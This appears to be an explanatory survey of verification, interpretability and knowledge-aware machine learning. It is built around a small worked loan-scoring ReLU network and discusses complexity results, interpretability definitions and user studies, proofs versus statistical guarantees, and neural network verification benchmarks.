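# Verifiable, interpretable and knowledge-aware machine learning: definitions, methods and trade-offs

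## Background: learned models and what people ask of them

Machine learning creates a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A lender with records of old loans can feed in each borrower's payment history and the outcome of the loan, and get a program that scores new applicants. People usually judge such a program by its accuracy on examples not used in the fitting, but accuracy doesn't cover everything they want from it. The lender may also want a guarantee about how the program will treat people who have not applied yet. A refused applicant may want to know how the program produced the score. Anyone who knows the loan business will expect the program to respect facts about payments that hold regardless of what the records contain.

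A learned model is *verifiable* if one can prove that it meets a stated requirement. It is *interpretable* if a person can understand how it reaches its outputs, and *knowledge-aware* if it uses facts or rules about its domain beyond the training examples. A method is *scalable* if it remains practical as the data, the model, the inputs or the requirement grow. These are working definitions. *Machine learning with requirements*, a manifesto for stating requirements before training starts, points out that "interpretable" in particular has no single agreed meaning.

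### How a small network computes

A model is a function that turns input numbers into an output. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that fitting can change. For example, the score w × x + b has two parameters, w and b. A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(0.8) is 0.8 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Without activation functions, a network of a hundred layers could be reduced to a single linear formula, because combining weighted sums plus constants in this way only produces another weighted sum plus a constant.

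The following network is small enough to work through by hand. A lender describes each applicant with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, x1, is the share of past loan payments that the applicant missed. The second, x2, is the share that the applicant either missed or paid late. A missed payment counts towards both, so x1 ≤ x2 for every real applicant. The risk score is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

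and the lender refuses the loan when y ≥ 0.25.

An applicant at (0.4, 0.9) missed 40% of payments and was late with another 50%. The first unit receives 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8 and passes it on unchanged. The second receives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and outputs zero. The score is 0.8 and the lender refuses the application.

| x1 | x2 | First unit | Second unit | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | refuse |
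| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | accept |

No applicant could produce the last row, because x1 is larger than x2 there, but the formula still returns a number. The second unit is active only on impossible inputs like this one. For every real applicant it outputs zero, so the score reduces to ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), and the lender refuses exactly when x1 + x2 is at least 0.75. Readers need to know that x1 can't exceed x2 to simplify the network this way; otherwise, the two units seem to counteract each other.

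The network has nine parameters: two weights and a bias for each ReLU unit, and two weights and a bias (here zero) for the final sum. Training is the search for good parameter values. It needs a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer on an example. Suppose the applicant at (0.4, 0.9) got a loan after all and defaulted, and the records mark a default as 1. With squared error as the loss function, the loss on this example is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

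Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and further where the loss is steeper. For the bias of −0.5, the slope of the loss is −2 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the bias rises by 0.04 to −0.46. If the other eight parameters stay fixed, the score rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.0256. A real training run adjusts all the parameters together, over many examples, and repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

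The loss in this procedure depends only on the recorded examples, not on anything else a lender knows about payments. A rule such as "missing more payments should never lower the risk score" therefore affects the parameters only as far as the examples reflect it.

### Accurate models that break known rules

The manifesto *Machine learning with requirements* describes five steps in the usual way of developing a model: curating the data, then creating, training, testing and deploying the model. Requirements are not part of any step, and developers who consider formal requirements at all normally do so during testing, when a failure may mean restarting the project. The manifesto also describes two cases where accurate models broke rules that people knew beforehand.

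ROAD-R is a collection of 22 annotated driving videos, each about eight minutes long, with 243 logical rules on which of 41 labels can go together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and it cannot move. Researchers trained six leading video-recognition networks on these videos. Each network gives every label a number between 0 and 1 and returns the labels whose numbers exceed a threshold. At every threshold the researchers chose, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. With 243 rules, a prediction has many chances to fail, and a working car would have other software to catch some of the errors. Even so, one network labelled a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

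The other case is medical. The chance that a patient develops diabetes within some number of years cannot fall as the number of years grows. The manifesto reports an experiment in which models were trained on the records of people aged 40 or over in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict this risk at each horizon from one year to ten. Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and random forests (averages of many decision trees) each violated this rule for about 20% of patients, by predicting a lower risk at a longer horizon. XGBoost, another method built from decision trees, and neural networks each violated it for over 99%. These figures count any drop, however slight, so they do not measure how badly the predictions would mislead a doctor. Random forests had the fewest violations of the four methods but the lowest accuracy at the five-year horizon, so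 a more accurate model does not necessarily satisfy the rule more often.

A rule about outputs would not have caught every failure. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers trained models to detect the disease from chest scans, but the comparison scans, taken from a widely used collection, were all of children. The models learned to distinguish children from adults. Someone who could see what the models relied on could have noticed the problem.

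### Why the four properties belong together

Older programs made this sort of judgement using rules that people had written. A lender might refuse anyone who missed more than 30% of payments, unless the missed payments fell within a single month. A loan officer can read that rule, a program can check whether it conflicts with another, and experts can write down what they know directly instead of relying on thousands of past cases to reveal it. Large sets of rules are harder to manage, because someone has to write another rule for every exception, and working out what the interacting rules imply can take a very long time.

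Thost, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020) compare machine learning with symbolic methods, which store knowledge as explicit statements and reason over them by logic, in *KR2ML*. The name stands for "Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Meets Machine Learning", a workshop held on 11 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers credit machine learning with great success across many applications, but list its need for large amounts of training data and its "lack of explainability and verifiability" as drawbacks. Symbolic methods offered reasoning that people could verify and interpret, but had become less prominent, in the organisers' view mainly because they did not scale. The workshop aimed to find out how each approach could help the other, with health records, laws, clinical guidelines and common sense as examples of knowledge that a learned model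 might use.

The announcement of the *1st International Joint Conference on Learning & Reasoning*, planned for Athens in the same year, describes deep learning as brittle and a black box. It also describes symbolic models as hard to adapt when new data arrive. For example, lending rules written for one generation of borrowers do not automatically adapt to the next.

Both statements are calls for papers, and they generalize broadly. A logistic regression with three inputs is a learned model that anybody can read, while a rule base with ten thousand entries is in practice too large for any one person to understand. The contrast holds best at the sizes where people want to use these systems, which is why scalability belongs in the list. Without it, the other three would be easy to achieve, since the two-unit loan network meets all of them if the reader knows that x1 ≤ x2.

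### P, NP and coNP

How well a method scales depends partly on the problem it has to solve. Complexity theory classifies problems by how much work they require. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can settle in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that runs in n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that runs in 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰.

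NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as everyday examples, which are hard to solve but easy to check once solved. coNP is the class of problems where every "no" answer has such a certificate. Problems in P belong to both classes.

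Claims about models tend to have the coNP form, in which a counterexample is quick to check but a proof must cover every case. The claim that the lender never refuses an applicant who missed at most 10% of payments is false, because the applicant at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is refused. The claim that it never refuses an applicant with x2 of at most 0.3 is true, but proving it requires reasoning about all such applicants. Since x1 cannot exceed x2, the sum is at most 0.6 and the score at most 0.1. This proof is short because the network has only two units. With 100 ReLU units, each on or off, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to rule out.

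Checking a route's length can be far easier than proving that no shorter route exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. Its length, 855,597 units on a mathematical map, can be checked by addition. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, 69 fewer than Helsgaun's. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one computer, they proved that his route was the shortest.

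A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. coNP-completeness is defined the same way for coNP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches.

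Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. If they were, everything "efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable", as Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts it. (In complexity theory, "verify" here means checking a supplied certificate, which is much easier than verifying a model.) Most researchers expect the classes to differ, and hardness results depend on that expectation. A problem can also turn out to be easier than it looked. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but three computer scientists in Kanpur only showed that it is in P in 2002.

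AI systems settled several related questions in late 2026 but left this one open. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the worst cases of 3SAT take time exponential in the number of switches, n. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that the model's algorithm runs in time of roughly exp(n/√log n), which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. Older lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but proofs that a problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete are unaffected.

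### What a proof covers

Formal verification began as a way to prove things about ordinary software, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) adapts its ideas to neural networks. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in sorted order. Nobody can write such a complete definition of correctness for predicting whether an applicant will default or detecting a pedestrian in a picture, and if somebody could, there would be little need to learn the task from examples. People therefore choose particular properties of a network to prove, and the value of the proof depends on which properties they choose.

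Mathematicians face a similar problem with computer-checked proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof, found by a version of its model Claude, of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted the proof. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic cautions in its documentation that Lean checks the statements encoded in its files, not whether those statements capture everything the paper claims.

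The loan network gives simpler examples. We can easily prove that the score never exceeds 1.5, since x1 and x2 are each at most 1. That proof is correct but of no use to an applicant. A lender might instead ask for a proof that the network never refuses anyone with x1 = 0. This claim is false, because the network refuses the applicant at (0, 0.8), who paid late four times out of five but always paid. The lender has to judge whether that refusal is a fault in the network or sensible lending, because no calculation on the network can settle it.

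The set of inputs that a proof covers needs to be stated just as carefully. Suppose the lender proves that the network refuses every real applicant for whom x1 + x2 is at least 0.75, and then a clerical error swaps the two columns of the database. An applicant at (0.1, 0.7), whom the network should refuse with a score of 0.3, is now entered as (0.7, 0.1). The second unit switches on, the score is −0.3, and the lender grants the loan. The proof is still correct, because it covered only inputs with x1 ≤ x2.

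## What interpretability means and how to test for it

Whether the loan network is interpretable depends on the reader, unlike the correctness of a proof about it. The network's formula is simple only to a reader who knows that x1 cannot exceed x2. Researchers have proposed several definitions of interpretability, which lead builders to measure quite different things.

### Understanding how a model works

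In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three ways of understanding how a model works. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand how its training method behaves, for example whether training always reaches the same solution.

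The loan network is simulatable, because anyone can work out a score with a pencil in a minute. It is less clearly decomposable. The inputs have plain meanings, and the first unit adds the two shares and subtracts an allowance, but the second unit lowers the score when missed payments outnumber missed and late payments together, which no lender would have reason to want. The network is weaker still on algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody has such a general guarantee for neural networks.

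A model can fail these tests even if its type is considered readable. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million. Following one applicant through it takes 20 steps, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction, and argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

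Decomposability can also mislead. A linear model's weight on flu vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs. Even if the formula looks simple, it is a mistake to read the weight as a fact about vaccines.

Lipton gives no way to measure any of his three categories. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability by asking multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable model types, still uses Lipton's categories but treats a limit on depth as enough to make a decision tree simulatable. A depth limit of five allows up to 32 leaves, and whether that is few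 enough for the tree to be simulatable depends on the reader.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model has a form restricted to make it useful to someone or consistent with something known about the domain, such as a score that can only rise with missed payments. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model people cannot read.

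Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one.

Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that two models use the same inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

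The loan network is a small example of the same gap. The rule "refuse when x1 + x2 is at least 0.75" agrees with the network on every real applicant. But on the record with swapped columns, (0.7, 0.1), the rule refuses and the network accepts.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A statement about one decision can be incomplete and still exactly true. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), the lender would have refused at x2 = 0.9 whatever x1 was, and anyone can check this without a full account of the network. However, restricting a model's form does not guarantee that people can read it, as the million-leaf tree shows. Rudin accepts that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, because what counts as readable differs between domains.

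### Testing with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They describe three levels of evidence for it:

- **Real task.** The intended users do their actual work with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses. Explanations written by other people provide a baseline.
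- **Simplified task.** Volunteers do a smaller exercise. In *forward simulation* they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation* they say what would have to change to get a different output.
- **Proxy.** Nobody takes part, and the researcher measures something like the number of features or the depth of a tree.

Proxies require few resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once researchers have validated them, for example through experiments with people. They add that proxies may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They think some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in practice.

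In forward simulation, participants can often predict an accurate model's output by guessing the true answer, without understanding the model. Suppose the loan network is right for 90% of applicants. An experienced loan officer who ignores the network and judges every applicant correctly would still match its output 90% of the time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) avoids this problem by balancing the cases the model gets right and wrong, so that participants can't succeed by guessing the true answer.

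In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested two popular proxies for interpretability, few features and visible internals. They recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Four groups of about 250 had help from a linear model, which used either two or eight features and had its coefficients either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. On ordinary apartments, all four versions of the model gave the same prediction, so only the presentation differed. For each of 12 test apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

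People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing the apartment prices it would predict. They did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although both groups would have done better on average by copying the predictions they were shown. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not.

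A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference in catching the error disappeared. The researchers suspected that the coefficients were distracting people from the odd apartment, so in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the combination of rooms was unusual. Without the warning, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model. With the warning, the coefficients made no significant difference.

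All four experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model, so loan officers might behave differently. Still, they are good evidence that a model can pass a simulation test and work poorly for its users on another task. Having a small number of visible coefficients was a valid proxy for how well people could predict the model's output, but not for how well they could notice its mistakes.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined how accurately an explanation marks what drives a decision, a proxy used to evaluate post-hoc explanations. They showed 200 people curves that belonged to class A if they contained a certain peak and to class B if they contained a certain valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve, and the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%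 of the peak or valley, with about 50 people at each level. They generated the classes themselves instead of training a model, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

| Highlight on the right stretch | Average correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
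| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the fall from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Raising an explanation method's score from 55% to 70% might therefore help nobody. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used, so correct predictions don't establish that a person knows the rule.

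### Measuring the work of answering questions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed a definition of interpretability that involves no human participants. It starts from questions that people ask about a decision. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question for models in the first class is a problem of lower complexity class, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

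Their formal models take yes-or-no inputs, but the questions also make sense for the loan network. As an example, we use the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), whom the lender refuses, and consider only real applicants, who have x1 ≤ x2.

The answer to a *minimum-change* query is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. Lowering x1 to 0 gives a score of 0.4, and lowering x2 as far as possible, to 0.4, gives a score of 0.3. Both scores lead to refusal, so the applicant has to change both features, for example to (0.1, 0.2).

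A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so small sets are more informative. Here x2 = 0.9 is sufficient by itself, because the score cannot fall below 0.4. The value x1 = 0.4 is also sufficient by itself, because x2 is then at least 0.4 and the score is at least 0.3. Checking whether a proposed set is a sufficient reason and finding a smallest one are separate problems.

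The *counting* query counts the ways of filling in the unknown features that lead to a particular decision. With numerical features, the count becomes a share. Suppose x1 is 0.1 and x2 is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The lender refuses when x2 is at least 0.65, which covers 0.35 of the range's length of 0.9, or about 39%.

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard these queries are to answer for three classes of models. The first is free binary decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but never test a feature twice along a path. The second is perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold. The third is multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with layers of units, here ReLU units.

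| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in a single step. #P is the counting version of NP, where the task is to count the certificates instead of deciding whether one exists. Researchers believe both are harder than NP.

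Checking a sufficient reason is harder for a large network than for a tree or a perceptron. In a tree, a program can discard every branch that contradicts the fixed values and check whether the remaining leaves agree. For a perceptron, it can give each free feature its least favourable value and calculate one sum. In a large network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, and no known shortcut works in every case.

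Neither trees nor perceptrons are better for every query. Suppose a scorecard gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four warning signs, and the lender refuses anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant has the signs worth 4, 3 and 1. The 4-point sign alone is not a sufficient reason for the refusal, but the 4-point and 3-point signs together are, since they total 7. Taking the largest contributions first always finds a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron. In a tree, a feature's importance depends on the branch, so features can't be ordered this way and a program may have to search a huge number of subsets.

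Counting, by contrast, is easier for trees, because each leaf covers its own block of inputs and a program can add up the blocks. For a perceptron with many different weights, counting the input combinations that reach the threshold is as hard as counting the solutions to a knapsack problem. The perceptron's disadvantage is smaller than it looks in the table, because a program can efficiently find the exact count if the weights are small whole numbers and an approximate count otherwise. Under standard assumptions, neither can be found efficiently for multilayer networks.

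*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that cover all of a model's decisions instead of one. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the decision for every input, whatever the values of the remaining features. The loan network's only global sufficient reason contains both features, although either feature alone determines the decision for the applicant at (0.4, 0.9).

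| Smallest sufficient reason for | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every decision | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Surprisingly, the global question is easier than the question about a single decision for trees and networks. This is because a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, meaning sets from which no feature can be dropped, whereas Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one minimal global set. A program can therefore try dropping features one at a time, in any order, and always reach the same set. For a network, a verifier has to check whether each feature can be dropped.

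Perceptrons show the opposite pattern because the order of contributions depends on the applicant. Checking whether the 1-point sign ever matters requires looking for a combination of the other signs worth exactly 4 points. This is easy with four signs, but with many signs and large weights it becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

The difficulty also depends on which inputs count as possible. If x1 could exceed x2, then x1 = 0.4 would no longer be a sufficient reason for refusal, because the input (0.4, 0) scores −0.4. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies models paired with a detector that excludes unrealistic inputs. It proves that how hard the model is to explain then depends mainly on how hard it is to answer the same questions about the detector. A program can find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree in polynomial time, but the task can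 become NP-hard when the detector is a more complex model.

The million-leaf tree is a serious objection to treating any of this as a full definition of interpretability. The tree belongs to an "interpretable" class because a computer can quickly check a sufficient reason on it, while the loan network belongs to the hardest class although its formula fits on one line. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion is definitive, and they point out that worst-case results may not describe the models used in practice. Their definition is useful for a builder who plans to give people computed answers about decisions, but it doesn't help much if people have to read the model itself.

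### Two proposals from 2026

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) agree that a user must be able to predict an interpretable model's outputs, but argue that this is not enough. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

*Inference equivariance*, the prediction condition, requires that when a user translates the inputs into familiar terms and predicts the result, the prediction matches the model's translated output. Nobody can check every case for a model of realistic size, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. A user might also predict correctly without understanding the model's internal behaviour, as some participants in the heatmap experiment seem to have done.

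The other conditions address these problems. *Information invariance* requires a compressed version of the input that keeps everything relevant to the task, which leaves fewer cases to check. *Concept-closure invariance* requires the model's variables to mean what the user means by them, so that "late payment" covers the same payments in the model as it does for the user. *Structural invariance* requires a form that the user can reason with. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A student who thinks only in weighted sums has no mental model that fits it, but a researcher who can also think in functions with a bend, such as ReLU, has one.

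These conditions rule out a decision tree over individual pixels, because a pixel is not a meaningful concept. They also rule out a model that predicts clear concepts and then combines them with an unrestricted deep network. The framework's main weakness is that applying it requires already knowing which forms the user can reason with. Finding that out takes experiments with people, so the formal definition does not replace them. The claim that four conditions suffice is also a hypothesis, as its proponents acknowledge.

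Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are more concerned with what people do with an insight. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for a goal outside interpretability research. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support that action. One example is a method for finding the demonstrations that harm a robot's training. The method achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

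This criterion would exclude a diagram of a network that nobody can use, but it can also miss successful explanations. An applicant who reads why the lender refused and correctly concludes that the refusal was fair may do nothing differently. Decisions can also get worse, as they did when people saw the apartment model's coefficients, so the evidence has to show that decisions improved. Orgad and colleagues also want comparisons with simpler methods. In one benchmark of ways to steer language models, prompting and further training often did better than methods based on interpretability.

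### Choosing a reader, a question and a test

Someone who has to build or judge a model can put these definitions to work by naming the reader, the question that the reader must answer, and a test that would show whether they can. For the loan network, the choices might look like this:

| Reader | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | What would have to change for me to get the loan? | The applicant proposes a change, and the tester runs the network on it |
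| Loan officer | Is this decision a mistake? | Officers review correct and incorrect decisions, including unusual cases, with and without the explanation |
| Auditor | Does the network ever use a forbidden feature? | Auditors examine several networks, some of which the tester has built to use it |
| Developer | What will the network do with faulty records? | Developers predict its outputs on records with swapped columns before running it |

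The applicant's question is a version of the minimum-change query, so a computed answer may be enough. The auditor's question is global, and answering it for a neural network may require a verifier. The officer's question is about the world as well as the model, so forward simulation would be the wrong test.

The tester should choose a pass mark in advance and measure performance rather than rely on opinions. *ReShap* (2026) includes a study in which 50 people infer a decision tree's moves in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and also rate their trust in the tree. The trust ratings cannot replace a measure of how accurate those inferences are. In the heatmap experiment, people's own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

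The order of the tasks can also affect the results. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people correctly answered 83.2% of warm-up questions about a new type of readable model. They always saw the new type before the older one, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Showing half the participants the older type first would have let the researchers check for this.

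If the readers pass, the builder can look for a proxy that tracks their results, such as the number of leaves, and use it to compare later versions of the model. The builder needs to test with people again for a new group of readers or a new question.

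## What verification means and how to write down what must hold

An auditor who wants to know whether a network ever uses a forbidden feature needs an answer about every possible input. Verification can provide one if somebody first writes the question as a formula. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form. Given a model f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, the task is to decide whether

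P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x.

A verifier tries to prove this statement or to find a counterexample, which is an input x where P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. P and Q together form the specification.

Suppose the lender claims that the loan network accepts everyone who missed or was late with at most 38% of payments. Then P is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.38 and Q is y < 0.25. The claim is false, because an applicant with x1 = x2 = 0.38 scores 0.38 + 0.38 − 0.5 = 0.26. If the limit were 37%, the claim would be true, because x1 + x2 would be at most 0.74 and the score at most 0.24.

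### Proofs, tests and statistical guarantees

Testing tries a finite number of inputs. It can find a counterexample, but when there are infinitely many inputs it can't show that none exists. In the 38% example, the counterexamples fill about 0.035% of the region that P describes. A tester who draws 1,000 points at random from that region has a 71% chance of missing them all.

Random samples can support a weaker, statistical guarantee. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses one such result. If a tester draws n random inputs and notes the highest output, then with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of all inputs give an output no higher than that. For R = 0.999, a sample of 4,603 makes this probability 99%. So if the network accepts all 4,603 sampled applicants, the tester can be 99% confident that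 it accepts at least 99.9% of the region. In the example, this conclusion would be correct even though the lender would still refuse the applicant at (0.38, 0.38).

Verification can also put guaranteed limits on a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the chance that a network's output is acceptable when its inputs follow a known distribution. If applicants were spread evenly over the region in the example, the chance of refusal would be 0.035%. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so the lender would need their actual distribution to calculate the real chance.

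Conformal prediction avoids that need. It uses held-out examples to calculate how wide a margin of error must be to contain a new example with, say, 95% probability. The method assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, which may stop being true when the lender starts advertising to students. It can handle networks that are too large and complex for existing methods of proof. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that neither kind of guarantee is stronger than the other, and suggests using proofs wherever somebody can write a specification. The difference matters a great deal when failures are rare but disastrous, because a 95% guarantee permits them.

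Cryptographers also use "verifiable" to mean that a company can prove it ran the model it promised. The company publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and sends a proof with each answer. The proof doesn't show that the answer is right or that the model meets any specification. It complements verification, though, because a guarantee about one model no longer applies if the company swaps in another, as Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkComposer*. With an existing system, they needed 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens (pieces of words), compared with less than a tenth of a second to run the model. Their own method is up to 6.84 times faster. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proves only random samples of the computation to save work, but at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation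 in every response and still pass the check.

### Requirements that people write in practice

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, is a good source of real specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit.

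Many of these specifications concern robustness. A classifier is robust around an input if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance of it. One benchmark uses colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and lets each of the 3,072 colour values change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Another uses a network with 138 million parameters and changes anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Writing such a specification requires correctly labelled examples but no other knowledge of what the photographs show. But according to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all work on verification uses small neighbourhoods like these, which cover a tiny part of the input space.

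A model also can't be robust everywhere unless it gives every input the same decision. The loan network accepts an applicant at (0.3, 0.44), who scores 0.24, and refuses one at (0.31, 0.45), who scores 0.26. Every decision boundary has neighbours like these. A builder has to choose the points around which the model should be robust, or adopt a definition that allows the decision to change close to the boundary.

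Monotonicity requirements compare two inputs. If one input is larger in some respect, its output must not be smaller (or, for some quantities, not larger). The aerospace company Collins submitted networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The accompanying specifications shift sensor readings by 5% to 20% and check that the estimate moves in the right direction. Another benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Fairness requirements can also compare two inputs. If two applicants differ only in a sensitive feature such as race, the output must be the same.

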